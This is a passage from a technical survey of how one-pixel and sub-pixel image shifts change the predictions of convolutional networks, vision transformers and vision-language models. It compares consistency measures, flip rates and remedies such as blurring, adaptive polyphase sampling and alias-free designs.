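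More recent work has mostly moved away from measuring distances. Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks*, point out that measuring how large a transformation must be to lower accuracy amounts to measuring the strength of an attack. They argue that tests on the final output don't show how a network represents invariance internally, and propose measures of how much its internal values vary when the input is transformed. C4DT, a centre at the Swiss university where ManiFool originated, says on its *ManiFool* page that it no longer actively supports the tool.

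*Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) tests vision-language models, which take an image and text as input and reply in text. It applies cyclic shifts, crops, rotations and scale changes from fixed ranges and reports two numbers. The instance flip rate is the share of transformed images for which the model's answer differs from its answer on the original. Image vulnerability is the share of original images for which any of the transformations changes the answer. This is close to one point on the survival curve, since it is the share of images whose nearest failure lies within the chosen range. Image vulnerability doesn't measure the distance to that failure, but it is easy to interpret and needs no gradients, so a tester can compute it for a commercial model that returns only its answers.

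## How often a one-pixel shift changes the prediction

Manitest and ManiFool search each image for a transformation that changes the prediction. A simpler test applies one tiny transformation, chosen in advance, to every image and counts the changed predictions. In the 2019 revision of their paper, Azulay and Weiss ran this test on 1,000 random images from the ImageNet validation set. They used six pretrained networks, three from Keras (VGG16, ResNet50 and InceptionResNetV2) and three from PyTorch (VGG16, ResNet50 and DenseNet121). Each network classified two copies of every image, one shifted or resized by a single pixel relative to the other.

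The one-pixel test involves no search, so it can't miss the nearest failure as ManiFool can. Its result is a proportion, so the usual margin of error for a sample of 1,000 applies. The highest rate of changed predictions was about 30 per cent. Azulay and Weiss point out that the shift was the same for all images and was not chosen to fool a network.

### Two measures of change

The top-1 change probability is the share of images for which *f*(*t*(*x*)) ≠ *f*(*x*), where *t* is the fixed one-pixel transformation. The mean absolute change uses the probabilities that a network computes from its scores. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of the network's top class on the original copy, and *p*(*t*(*x*)) the probability of that same class on the transformed copy. The mean absolute change is the average of |*p*(*t*(*x*)) − *p*(*x*)| over all images.

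The second measure is needed because a tiny change in score can flip a near-tie. Suppose a network gives a photograph a probability of 0.401 for one breed of terrier and 0.399 for another. If the shift moves 0.002 from the first breed to the second, the top-1 prediction changes. The top-1 change probability counts this image as a complete failure, while the mean absolute change is only 0.002. Conversely, if the probability of the top class falls from 0.95 to 0.55, the prediction stays the same, but the mean absolute change is 0.40.

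The mean absolute change depends partly on how a network converts scores into probabilities. Suppose a shift changes the scores of two classes from 2 and 1 to 1.5 and 1.2. Softmax gives the top class a probability of 0.73 before the shift and 0.57 after it, a change of 0.16. If the network doubled all its scores, the probabilities would be 0.88 and 0.65, a change of 0.24. Doubling the scores doesn't change the ranking of the classes, so it doesn't affect the top-1 change probability. A difference in mean absolute change between two networks may therefore reflect their confidence as well as their stability.

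### Four ways to change an image by one pixel

Most of these networks take an input of 224 by 224 pixels, but photographs come in many sizes, so a program must crop or resize each one. All four of the study's protocols change this step.

| Protocol | The one-pixel change | What it keeps | What it distorts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop | A random square of the photograph, resized to fit the network, moves diagonally by one pixel | Object sizes like those in training | Content outside the square disappears, and the two copies differ slightly at the edges |
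| Embedding in black | The photograph, with its shorter side reduced to 100 pixels, moves by one pixel inside a black frame | The whole photograph, in both copies | The object is small and the frame creates hard edges |
| Embedding with inpainting | The same movement, but a weighted average of nearby pixels fills the frame | The whole photograph, without a black frame | The object is small and its surroundings are artificial |
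| Rescaling | The embedded photograph stays in place and grows by one pixel, for example from 100 to 101 | The whole photograph and its position | The object is small, and resizing recalculates its pixels |

According to Azulay and Weiss, a person can't see the difference between the two copies in any of the four protocols, and recognises the object equally well in both.

A one-pixel shift may not be the same distance in each protocol. In the embedding protocols, the photograph moves by one pixel of the network's input. In the crop protocol, judging by its description, the square seems to move within the original photograph, before resizing. A one-pixel shift would then move the input image by half a pixel if the square is 448 pixels wide, and by two pixels if it is 112 pixels wide. The crop and embedding results would therefore differ in step size as well as in how the image looks.

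### One architecture, two very different rates

Azulay and Weiss report exact figures for the crop and black-frame protocols.

| | VGG16 (PyTorch) | VGG16 (Keras) | ResNet50 (PyTorch) | ResNet50 (Keras) | DenseNet121 (PyTorch) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 change probability, crop | 0.062 | 0.05 | 0.061 | 0.14 | 0.068 |
| Top-1 change probability, black frame | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
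| Mean absolute change, crop | 0.038 | 0.027 | 0.04 | 0.058 | 0.045 |
| Mean absolute change, black frame | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.086 | 0.093 | 0.079 |

With crops, the PyTorch networks change their prediction on about one image in sixteen, and the black frame roughly triples that rate. Most strikingly, the Keras copy of ResNet50 changes its prediction more than twice as often as the PyTorch copy with crops, and almost one and a half times as often with black frames. Chance doesn't explain this difference. The 95 per cent margin of error is about 1.5 percentage points on the rate of 0.061 and about 2.2 points on the rate of 0.14, for a sample of 1,000 images.

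The copies share an architecture, but their weights (the values a network learns in training) come from different training runs. The packages may also differ in how they prepare images or in small details of the layers. The study doesn't separate these causes.

The gap also affects comparisons between architectures. In Keras, ResNet50 has a rate of 0.14 on crops and the older VGG16 has a rate of 0.05, which suggests that ResNet50 is much less stable. In PyTorch the two rates are 0.061 and 0.062. Whether newer convolutional designs appear more sensitive to shifts therefore depends partly on which weights a tester downloads. Comparing architectures would require several training runs of each, with the same recipe, to show how much the rate varies from run to run.

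How often a one-pixel shift changes a classifier's prediction depends on its weights and on how the images are shifted, so any quoted rate should specify both. ResNet50 changed its prediction 29 per cent of the time in one test, but 6 per cent in another that used different weights and a different protocol.

With black frames, the Keras ResNet50 changes its prediction 45 per cent more often than the PyTorch copy, but its mean absolute change in probability is only 8 per cent larger. One explanation is that the Keras copy's top classes are more often nearly tied on these unusual images, so a similar change in probability is more likely to change the prediction.

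Neither measure shows how large the change was on the images whose prediction flipped. For the PyTorch ResNet50 with crops, 61 of 1,000 images flipped, and the mean absolute change of 0.04 gives a total of 40 across all images. If all 61 flips were near-ties with a change of 0.01 each, they would account for only 0.6 of that total, and the other 939 images would need an average change of 0.042, which is possible. So the mean absolute change makes it less likely that near-ties explain the flips but doesn't rule it out. Averaging the change over only the flipped images would give a direct answer.

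### Small pictures and unusual photographs

The black frame both adds a border and makes the object small. To find out how much the size matters, Azulay and Weiss varied the size of the embedded photograph. At around 220 pixels, close to the input size of VGG16 and ResNet50, a one-pixel shift or rescaling changed the prediction about 10 per cent of the time. At around 100 pixels, the rate for the more modern networks was about 30 per cent.

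Their explanation is that the networks learned invariance only for images like those in the training set, where objects rarely appear so small. But shrinking the picture from 220 pixels wide to 100 also more than doubles the size of a one-pixel shift relative to the object. This experiment can't separate the two effects.

Photographers tend to centre the subject and fill the frame with it, a habit that Azulay and Weiss call the photographer's bias. They marked the dogs' eyes by hand in ImageNet's "Tibetan terrier" class and measured the eyes' positions and the distance between them. Almost all the images were centred close-ups of the dog's face. A statistical test showed that the other classes were biased as well. A network trained on such images can reach zero training error while being invariant only within a narrow range of positions and sizes. Random cropping during training varies the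 position only for the photographs in the training set.

A more direct test needed a score for how typical an image is. They calculated it as follows:

1. Pass the image through ResNet50 and record the values in its penultimate layer, just before the final classification.
2. Do the same for every image in the ImageNet training set.
3. Compare the image with each training image by the normalised correlation of these values, which is 1 when the two patterns match exactly.
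4. Average the correlations of the ten most similar training images. A high average means a typical image.

They then applied the crop protocol to 1,000 random validation images. Both measures of change were close to zero for the most typical images, while the top-1 change probability approached 0.3 for the least typical. The pattern was similar in all three networks. A dog photographed from a distance among other objects scores lower on typicality than a close-up of its face. None of these images had a frame around them, so ordinary photographs can be as fragile as artificially embedded ones. An average over a whole test set, such as 0.061, combines images that almost never fail with images that often do.

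Typicality might just reflect confidence, since a network tends to be sure about images that resemble many training images, and a sure prediction is harder to flip. Azulay and Weiss checked this by using one network's confidence to predict how sensitive the other networks were. Confidence did predict sensitivity, but apparently less well than typicality did. The method is also somewhat circular, because ResNet50 supplied the similarity scores and was one of the networks tested. Azulay and Weiss answer that earlier research found this kind of similarity to be much the same whichever network computes it.

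### Are the protocols too artificial?

Azulay and Weiss raise the obvious objection that the networks never trained on small photographs in black frames, so their failure on these images is weak evidence of how they behave in normal use. They reply by distinguishing two kinds of invariance.

A fully translation-invariant system gives the same output for any pattern and a shifted copy of it, even if the pattern resembles nothing in the training set. One example is a classifier that uses only an image's power spectrum, which records how much coarse and fine detail the image contains but not where. A partially invariant system, such as a support vector machine trained on shifted copies of its examples, does this only for patterns that resemble its training data. The black-frame results are relevant to full invariance, because a fully invariant network would pass the test however strange the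 picture looked.

The reply holds if the question is what the networks learned, but it's less helpful to someone who wants to know how often a classifier's prediction will change on ordinary photographs. For that, the crop rates of 0.05 to 0.14 are better evidence than the black-frame rates. The results for atypical photographs weaken the objection more than the definition does, because they show high failure rates without any artificial border.

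A tester could also avoid both the border and the small object by using the mosaic of Alabau-Bosque and colleagues. A one-pixel shift then produces only one artefact, a seam near the edge of the picture.

Full invariance isn't always desirable. If almost all terriers in a data set appear as centred close-ups, size and position are useful clues to the class. Azulay and Weiss warn that forcing a network to ignore them for every possible pattern may reduce its accuracy on such data.

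### What the rate responds to

A useful measure of instability should fall when the suspected cause is removed. The simplest check is to test a network without subsampling, which should be invariant to every shift by the argument about convolutional layers. Azulay and Weiss trained two networks similar to AlexNet on CIFAR-10, one with subsampling and one without. Both reached about 80 per cent accuracy. The network without subsampling was perfectly stable under one-pixel shifts, even on pictures shrunk and placed in a black frame, which it had not seen in training. So a black frame makes predictions change only in networks that already depend on position.

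The rate also rises with depth. They trained a separate classifier on the output of successive layers in three networks, including 133 layers below the last in InceptionResNetV2. With the crop protocol, a one-pixel shift changed the prediction less than 5 per cent of the time for classifiers on early layers, and more often for those on later layers. This fits the idea that repeated subsampling causes the sensitivity. However, classifiers built on early layers usually make far more errors, and a poor classifier can be stable for uninteresting reasons, such as always giving the same answer.

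Zhang's remedy, blurring before subsampling, lowered the rate only slightly. A one-pixel shift still changed the blurred networks' predictions about 15 per cent of the time with small embedded pictures. With crops, the rate still reached 20 per cent for atypical images, while predictions for typical images were stable. Someone who tested only typical photographs would have found almost no failures with or without the blur, and might have concluded that the problem was solved.

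Extra training data had a similarly narrow effect. Azulay and Weiss trained one ResNet50 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, another on images shrunk and placed at random positions on a black background, and a third on images enlarged and cropped. Each kind of extra data improved stability mainly for images in the size range used in training. A network can therefore do well on a one-pixel test because it was trained on the same protocol, so testers should include at least one protocol not used in training.

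### One-pixel tests on newer models

The six networks are now old, but Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, ran one-pixel crop tests on newer ones, including the large pretrained models CLIP and DINOv2, and still found changed predictions. There seems to be no exact repeat of the 2019 test on classifiers released in 2025 or 2026, but several recent studies ran similar tests on vision transformers and vision-language models.

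Vision transformers share a weak point, the grid that cuts an image into patches. Ercan (2026), in *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers*, moved this grid by half a patch horizontally, vertically or both, and averaged the results from these three positions and the original. Ercan tested DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 on labelling every pixel, estimating depth and matching points between images. Averaging improved the main score in every comparison, and the gain was 0.76 to 1.39 points for labelling the pixels of everyday scenes. The models' outputs must therefore depend on the grid's position, because averaging identical outputs would have changed nothing.

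Reading text can depend even more on position. *How Much Information Can a Vision Token Hold?* (2026) tested DeepSeek-OCR, a model that reads text from images, using a method much like Azulay and Weiss's black-frame protocol. It placed a slightly reduced picture of text on a larger canvas and moved it in steps of 2 pixels, up to 16 pixels in each direction. At text densities where the errors fluctuated, the model read nearly all the badly misread samples almost perfectly at some other position. The samples were therefore legible, and the errors came largely from where the patch boundaries cut the characters.

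*Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) tests models that answer questions about images. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly found two monarch butterflies in a picture, but changed its answer to "no" after a cyclic shift of two pixels. The probability of the answer changed a great deal, so the two answers were not nearly tied. The full test used cyclic sideways shifts of 4, 8, 12 and 16 pixels in both directions. On NaturalBench, a set of 7,600 questions about photographs, 6 per cent of the shifts changed this model's answer, and 17 per cent of the images were affected by at least one shift. If the failures had been spread at random, the eight shifts would have affected about 39 per cent of the images. The failures are therefore concentrated on a minority of fragile images, much as typicality would predict. On a smaller sample of 560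 images, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have since replaced, changed their answers on 8 and 7 per cent of the shifts.

The rate also depends on the type of question. On another benchmark, SEED-Bench, Rosenfeld and colleagues found that at least one shift changed the answer for 31 per cent of the images with counting questions, but only 14 per cent of those with questions about the overall scene. A rate for a vision-language model therefore needs a description of the questions, just as a rate for a classifier needs a description of the images.

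*Same Answer, Different Representations* reports almost identical figures on SEED-Bench for Qwen3-VL-2B, a later model. Cyclic shifts changed the answer 6.2 per cent of the time, and 16.8 per cent of the images had their answer changed at least once. The paper also records the margin, the difference in log-probability between the model's chosen answer and the strongest alternative, as a direct measure of how close the answer was to a tie. The shifts made 694 correct answers wrong and 618 wrong answers correct, a net loss of only 76.

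## Agreement between two shifted copies of an image

A one-pixel test compares two copies of an image that always lie the same distance apart. Zhang measured agreement more broadly. He shifted each image twice, by two random amounts, and counted how often the network gave both copies the same top-1 prediction. This share is the network's consistency:

consistency = E[ 1{ *f*(*t*₁(*x*)) = *f*(*t*₂(*x*)) } ].

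The term in square brackets is 1 if the two predictions match and 0 if they differ. E is the average over the images *x* and the random shifts *t*₁ and *t*₂.

The two copies can lie many pixels apart, and neither has to be the original, centred image. This usually makes consistency a harder test than a one-pixel shift. PyTorch's ResNet50 changed its prediction on 6.1 per cent of images in Azulay and Weiss's one-pixel crop test, while Zhang found different predictions for 10.8 per cent of his pairs. The two tests used differently prepared images, so distance may not explain the whole gap, but it does matter. When Shifman and Weiss tested a ResNet50, 94.5 per cent of predictions stayed the same under random shifts of up to one pixel, compared with 91.6 per cent under shifts of up to nine pixels.

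Later papers often compare one shifted copy with the original image and also call the result consistency, but this can give a different number from comparing two randomly shifted copies. Suppose a network classifies a photograph as a terrier at 90 per cent of positions and as a spaniel at the other 10 per cent. Two random copies agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. If the network classifies the original as a terrier, a random copy agrees with it 90 per cent of the time. Networks mostly train on centred objects, so the original position probably gives the more common answer, and comparing with the original tends to produce higher scores.

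The same consistency score can result from very different patterns of failure. Zhang's 10.8 per cent disagreement could arise if about a fifth of the images switched between two classes at half their positions and the rest never changed, or if every image had a second class at about 6 per cent of its positions.

### How much blurring helps

Zhang used consistency to test his remedy for aliasing, which was to blur before each subsampling step. He tried three filters on ImageNet, with weights in the ratios 1:1, 1:2:1 and 1:4:6:4:1, and cropped the shifted copies from a larger picture at different offsets.

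| Network | Accuracy without blur | Consistency without blur | Two-value filter | Three-value filter | Five-value filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.55 | 78.18 | 81.33 | 82.15 | 82.51 |
| VGG16 | 71.59 | 88.52 | 89.24 | 89.60 | 90.19 |
| ResNet34 | 73.30 | 87.56 | 89.14 | 89.32 | 89.49 |
| ResNet50 | 76.16 | 89.20 | 89.96 | 90.91 | 91.31 |
| ResNet101 | 77.37 | 89.81 | 91.04 | 91.62 | 91.74 |

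The filters raised ResNet50's consistency by 0.8, 1.7 and 2.1 points. Switching to ResNet101, which has twice as many layers, raised it by only 0.6 points. Even so, the widest filter removed only about a fifth of ResNet50's disagreements, reducing them from 10.8 to 8.7 per cent of pairs.

ResNet50's accuracy also rose, by 0.7 to 0.9 points. Zhang had not expected this, because blurring removes information. In this table, more accurate networks are generally more consistent, but VGG16 is more consistent than ResNet34 despite being less accurate.

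The effect was larger on CIFAR-10 when the training images had not been shifted. A VGG network trained this way had a consistency of 88.1 per cent under cyclic shifts, and a seven-value blur filter raised it to 98.1 per cent. Training on shifted images without the filter raised it less, to 96.6 per cent.

Zhang also let the network adjust the filter weights during training. Accuracy held steady, but consistency fell from 98.0 to 97.5 per cent with the three-value filter and from 98.4 to 97.3 per cent with the five-value one. He attributes the drop to the training objective, which rewards correct answers but does not explicitly reward shift invariance, so training does little to preserve a filter that provides it.

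### Why adaptive sampling reaches 100 per cent

Blurring leaves small differences between the subsampled versions of an image and its shifted copy, and later layers can enlarge them. In *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, Chaman and Dokmanić (2020) avoid these differences by making the two subsampled versions identical except for a possible shift.

A stride of 2 in both directions allows four sampling grids for a feature map, each combining even or odd rows with even or odd columns. As in Zhang's pooling example, a cyclic shift by one pixel moves every value to a different grid. The shifted map contains the same four sets of values in a different order. Adaptive polyphase sampling uses this fact in three steps.

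1. It splits the feature map into its four subsampled versions, keeping all channels together.
2. It computes the norm of each version.
3. It passes on the version with the largest norm.

Moving values around does not change their norm, so the layer selects the same set for the original and the shifted copy. Later layers then receive the same values, possibly shifted. ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, gives equal outputs for equal inputs, so it cannot create a difference. The average over all positions at the end of the network removes any remaining shift. In a ResNet, the shortcut connections must use the grid selected on the main path so that the two line up.

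Chaman and Dokmanić tested four ResNets on CIFAR-10 with cyclic shifts of up to three pixels. Consistency was between 89.0 and 91.9 per cent for the unmodified networks, between 96.5 and 98.2 per cent with the widest blur, and 100 per cent for all four with adaptive sampling. Adaptive sampling also raised accuracy on unshifted images, for example from 91.96 to 93.97 per cent for ResNet-18. This gain largely disappeared when the networks were trained on shifted images, which suggests that adaptive sampling and training on shifted images partly provide the same benefit.

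Consistency on ImageNet rose from 80.4 to 100 per cent for a ResNet-18 under shifts of up to 32 pixels. Two versions that combined adaptive sampling with blurring were inconsistent on 2 and 10 of the 50,000 images. In those images, two of the grids had equal norms, so the rule for choosing between them did not give a unique answer.

The argument depends on the shift being cyclic. In a cropped copy, new pixels enter at one edge and others leave at the opposite edge, so the two images no longer contain the same values. Each convolutional layer spreads the difference further from the edge, and a network can lose invariance even without subsampling. When Chaman and Dokmanić switched to crops and filled the borders with zeros, ResNet-18 with adaptive sampling fell from 100 to 95.1 per cent agreement, still above the unmodified network's 90.8 per cent.

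Even cyclic shifts can lower consistency if the image's width cannot be halved evenly at every subsampling step. An image 30 pixels wide becomes a feature map 15 values wide after one step. Taking every second value of that row does not wrap around evenly, because the first and last positions are neighbours under a cyclic shift but are both odd. On CIFAR-10 images cropped to this size, the consistency of ResNet-18 with adaptive sampling was 98.1 per cent.

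### Shifts by a fraction of a pixel

Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry (2023), in *Alias-Free Convnets*, point out that a moving camera rarely shifts a picture by a whole number of pixels. Adaptive sampling fails on fractional shifts, although it handles whole-pixel shifts. For example, in the cyclic signal 0, 0, 2, 0, it chooses between the first and third values (0, 2) and the second and fourth (0, 0). It keeps 0, 2, which has an average of 1. After a whole-pixel shift, the signal becomes 0, 0, 0, 2, and adaptive sampling again keeps 0, 2.

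A half-pixel shift with bilinear interpolation replaces each value with the average of two neighbours, which gives (0, 1, 1, 0). The two selections are now (0, 1) and (1, 0), and both average 0.5. Interpolation has created a value that was not in the original signal, so no grid can recover the original selection.

Michaeli and his co-authors tested ConvNeXt, a convolutional design from 2022, on the ImageNet validation set. They compared its prediction for each image before and after a random cyclic shift and averaged the results over five runs. They used sinc interpolation for the half-pixel shifts.

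| Version of ConvNeXt | Accuracy | Consistency, whole-pixel shifts | Consistency, half-pixel shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 82.12 | 94.816 | 92.034 |
| Adaptive polyphase sampling | 82.11 | 99.998 | 93.227 |
| Alias-free | 81.04 | 100.000 | 100.000 |

Adaptive sampling removed almost all the changes under whole-pixel shifts, but only about one in seven under half-pixel shifts. The transformer that Michaeli and Soudry tested in 2025 showed the same pattern.

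The alias-free network in the last row also removes the aliasing caused by activation functions, the non-linear functions applied to each value separately. Functions such as ReLU create detail too fine for any grid to represent, but a polynomial raises frequencies only by a limited factor. Squaring a wave, for example, doubles its frequency, since cos² θ = ½ + ½ cos 2θ. The network can therefore avoid aliasing by enlarging the feature map, applying a polynomial of degree 2, and removing the frequencies that the original grid cannot hold before returning to that grid. It also removes high frequencies completely before subsampling, whereas Zhang's filters only weaken them.

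Michaeli and colleagues added these changes one at a time. With every change except the enlargement step, consistency under half-pixel shifts was 97.0 per cent. The enlargement step raised it to 100 per cent, but accuracy fell by 1.08 points, training time rose from 84 hours to 418, and the time to classify an image rose from 1.39 milliseconds to 9.16. They expect a more efficient implementation to reduce the extra time considerably.

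The guarantee covers cyclic shifts of any size if the image contains no detail too fine for its pixel grid. Michaeli and colleagues defend this condition by noting that a lens removes detail beyond a certain fineness and designers match the sensor to that limit. This is a good argument for the light reaching the sensor, but cameras then process the image in non-linear ways before saving it. With bilinear interpolation, the network is no longer perfectly invariant, but it still did better than the other two versions in their tests.

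### A one-pixel shift that a camera could produce

When a camera turns slightly, a column of pixels leaves the picture on one side and a new column enters on the other, which Shifman and Weiss call a realistic shift. They simulated it by resizing photographs to 256 by 256 pixels and moving a crop of 224 by 224 pixels inside them. They tested 1,000 ImageNet validation images, chosen at random from those in which the object stays in view wherever the crop lies, so that a shift could not push the object out of the frame.

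Shifman and Weiss tested whether shifting an image changes its representation as well as its label. A representation is a list of numbers that a network such as DINOv2 produces from an image, and many systems use it as the input to other programs that do different tasks. It almost always changes a little when the image moves, so the tester needs a rule for which changes count. For each test image, Shifman and Weiss found the nearest neighbour, meaning the image with the most similar representation, among 1,300 other images from the same class. If the shifted copy had a different nearest neighbour, they counted its representation as changed.

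The table gives the share of images for which the label or the nearest neighbour stayed the same after realistic shifts of up to one pixel. The "random" columns use one shift drawn at random, and the "every" columns require the label or neighbour to stay the same under all allowed shifts. Open-CLIP is a version of CLIP trained on two billion image-text pairs, and the alias-free network is the one described above.

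| Model | Same label, random shift | Same label, every shift | Same neighbour, random shift | Same neighbour, every shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 94.50 | 86.45 | 75.96 | 46.33 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 97.92 | 94.35 | 86.33 | 65.58 |
| Open-CLIP | 94.44 | 85.37 | 81.98 | 57.01 |
| DINOv2 | 97.60 | 93.45 | 84.77 | 62.42 |
| Alias-free network | 99.05 | 97.28 | 96.46 | 89.77 |

Shifman and Weiss report that a one-pixel shift significantly changes the representation of about 40 per cent of images in open-CLIP and DINOv2, and that models built for cyclic shifts can still be fooled 11 per cent of the time. Both figures count images whose nearest neighbour changes under the most harmful shift. The table gives 43.0 per cent for open-CLIP, 37.6 for DINOv2 and 10.2 for the alias-free network. The most harmful shift changed the predicted label for 14.6, 6.6 and 2.7 per cent of images respectively,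 so the 11 per cent is not a rate of changed classifications.

The nearest-neighbour criterion is also strict. All 1,300 candidates belong to the same class, and some may be almost equally similar to the test image, so a tiny change in the representation can alter which one is nearest. In one of the paper's examples, a photograph of a baby with a lens cap, DINOv2's nearest neighbour alternated among four training images as the crop moved across 1,024 positions. Shifman and Weiss note that these neighbours resembled the photograph, and conclude that the representation was meaningful but not robust. Such a change would be visible to the user of an image search that returns one result, but it may not matter for classification. Recording how much the similarity of the original neighbour fell would help separate large changes from near-ties.

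### Choosing the same crop twice

Shifman and Weiss also propose a remedy that needs no retraining. Their program scores every possible smaller crop of the image with a fixed formula and gives the network only the highest-scoring crop. A shifted copy contains nearly all the same crops, so the program usually selects the same one and the network receives exactly the same input.

The formula doesn't need to find the object. One version multiplies the crop by a fixed pattern of random numbers, sums the results and keeps the remainder after a division. The other uses a Mexican hat filter, a traditional blob detector, which responds to a central region that stands out from its surroundings.

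An image 224 pixels wide has 85 possible positions in each direction for a crop 140 pixels wide. If the image may move by one pixel either way, the crops of all its shifted copies together cover 87 positions in each direction, and 83 of these appear in every copy. If the highest score is equally likely to fall at any position, it falls on a shared crop with a probability of at least (83/87)² ≈ 0.91, in which case the prediction stays the same under every one-pixel shift. For shifts of up to nine pixels, this lower bound drops to (67/103)² ≈ 0.42.

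The measured results were better than the bound, because a good network often gives the same answer for two different crops. With the Mexican hat filter, the share of images that kept their nearest neighbour under every one-pixel shift rose from 62.4 to 95.1 per cent for DINOv2, and the share that kept their label rose from 93.5 to 98.8 per cent.

Shifman and Weiss give the loss in accuracy as 1 per cent in their summary. In their table, DINOv2 fell from 84.1 per cent to 82.4 with the Mexican hat filter and 82.7 with the random one. ConvNeXt-L fell much more, from 83.5 to 78.9 and 78.1 per cent. A crop of 140 by 140 pixels contains only 39 per cent of the original area, which apparently reduces DINOv2's accuracy less than ConvNeXt-L's. Shifman and Weiss expect no loss if the program crops 224 pixels from a larger picture, as ordinary ImageNet testing does, but there would be fewer positions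 to choose from and the guarantee would be weaker.

With crops that wrap around the edges, the method reaches 100 per cent consistency under whole-pixel cyclic shifts, and DINOv2's accuracy hardly changes (83.9 per cent against 84.1). The method does not cover shifts by a fraction of a pixel.

### Measuring change inside the network

Label agreement compares only the network's final output, so it can't show where in the network the instability begins. For each layer and each possible shift, Zhang shifted the original image's feature map and measured its cosine distance from the shifted image's feature map. This distance ignores the overall size of the feature values and is zero when their pattern moves exactly with the image.

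In a VGG network on CIFAR-10, the distance was zero in every layer before the first subsampling step. After that step, it was zero only for shifts by a multiple of the total stride, which reaches 32 after the fifth step. Because the images are 32 pixels wide, a cyclic shift of 32 pixels restores the original, so no shift that changes the image is then guaranteed to preserve the features. Blurring removed the sharp increases in distance at the subsampling layers.

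An image's features can change a lot without changing its label. Michaeli and colleagues compared the feature maps of 64 images before and after a half-pixel shift. In both the unmodified ConvNeXt and the version with adaptive sampling, the maps differed by more than 50 per cent on average in every layer, yet over 92 per cent of labels stayed the same. Their measure divides each difference by the larger of the two values, so differences between values near zero can count as much as differences between large ones. The 50 per cent may therefore overstate how much useful information changed.

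In *SEIS*, Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026) distinguish two ways that moving an image can affect a network's features. The network may lose information about the image's layout, or it may keep that information but store it at different positions. They compare a layer's values for the original and transformed images using canonical correlation analysis, which finds the combinations of values in two data sets that correlate most strongly. The equivariance score is the average strength of these correlations, and it is high if a linear formula can recover one set of features from the other. The invariance score also requires the matching combinations to use the same positions in both feature maps.

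To check the scores, Lin and colleagues transformed feature maps directly. With no transformation, both scores were close to 1. After shifts, rotations and scaling, the equivariance score stayed above 0.85 while the invariance score dropped sharply, as it should when the features move but are not lost. For random data, both scores were close to 0.

They then tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, with combined rotations of up to 15 degrees, shifts of up to 5 per cent and small changes of scale. The invariance score rose from about 0.11 in the early layers to 0.34 in the deepest, while the equivariance score started at about 0.95 and fell with depth. In the deepest layer, training on transformed images raised the equivariance score from about 0.45 to 0.62 and the invariance score from about 0.28 to 0.41. Label agreement would show at most that this training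 made the predictions more stable, while the two scores show that the network also kept more information about the image's layout.

A network can have a low invariance score and still give consistent predictions, so the score cannot replace consistency. If the features move exactly with the image, a shift changes their positions, which makes the score low, but averaging over all positions still gives the same prediction. Lin and colleagues found invariance scores between about 0.03 and 0.06 throughout a vision transformer. They left out the class token, a separate vector from which many vision transformers compute their prediction, so these low scores are weak evidence of how often the label changes. The method also detects only linear relationships between the features.

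### What a score of 100 per cent certifies

A test can give a perfect score to a classifier that still fails at some shifts. Suppose a classifier fails at exactly one of the 1,024 possible cyclic shifts of each test image. A test that draws one random shift per image would report a consistency of about 99.9 per cent, and could easily report 100 per cent if the test set is small. A proof, such as the one for the alias-free network, covers every shift of the stated kind on any image.

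This makes the guarantee especially useful for unfamiliar images. Chaman and Dokmanić turned the CIFAR-10 test images upside down and repeated their cyclic test. The consistency of a ResNet-18 trained on shifted images fell from 97.8 to 84.9 per cent, while the networks with adaptive sampling stayed at 100 per cent.

The same experiment shows that the guarantee does not extend to accuracy. The best network with adaptive sampling classified only 47.6 per cent of the upside-down images correctly, compared with 94.5 per cent of the normal ones. These networks reach 100 per cent consistency even before training, when they have learned nothing about the classes.

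A perfect score under whole-pixel cyclic shifts also does not certify agreement under sub-pixel or realistic shifts. No architecture can guarantee a correct answer under every realistic shift, since some shifts move the object out of view.

Michaeli and colleagues name some settings in which cyclic shifts are realistic. When an object moves across a uniform background, as in a photograph of a retina on black, the result looks the same as a cyclic shift of the whole picture, as long as the object stays inside the frame. Turning a 360-degree panoramic camera, like those on some autonomous cars, also produces a cyclic shift, but only horizontally.

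## Flip rates along gradually changing image sequences

Zhang's consistency test compares two copies of an image at random positions. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, instead used series of pictures that each differ slightly from the one before, like frames from a slowly panning camera. Their benchmark, ImageNet-P, measures how often a classifier's top-1 prediction changes from one frame to the next. They argue that erratic predictions undermine users' trust in a system. People are much more consistent about what they see when a scene changes gradually.

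### Ten sequences for each photograph

ImageNet-P has ten types of small change, or perturbation, and each turns a photograph from ImageNet's validation set into a sequence of more than 30 frames. Two perturbations add noise (Gaussian and shot noise), two add blur (motion and zoom blur), one adds snow and one changes the brightness. The other four are geometric:

- Translate slides the picture from right to left by one pixel per frame.
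- Rotate turns the picture.
- Tilt imitates a small change of viewpoint by rotating the picture slightly in three dimensions.
- Scale changes the picture's size.

Except in the noise sequences, each frame is a slightly altered version of the previous one, so the changes add up. Hendrycks and Dietterich kept the steps small so that repeating them would not take the picture far from ordinary photographs.

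A translate sequence moves the picture by about 30 pixels in total. Many convolutional networks have a total stride of 32, so the sequence covers nearly all horizontal positions relative to the network's sampling grid. It contains no vertical shifts, and no sequence combines a shift with a rotation.

The benchmark also includes four extra perturbations (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and shear) for tuning methods without using the test data. The project's documentation, as reproduced by the open-source software catalogue Ecosyste.ms, describes the sequences as MP4 videos. Video compression usually alters pixels slightly, so it may cause a few of the changes in prediction.

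### From flips to the mean flip rate

A flip is a change of prediction between two frames. Let *x*ⱼ be frame *j* of a sequence with *n* frames, and suppose there are *m* sequences for a given perturbation. The flip probability is

FP = 1/(*m*(*n* − 1)) · Σ (over the *m* sequences) Σ (*j* = 2 to *n*) 1{ *f*(*x*ⱼ) ≠ *f*(*x*ⱼ₋₁) }.

In words, it is the share of neighbouring frame pairs whose top-1 predictions differ.

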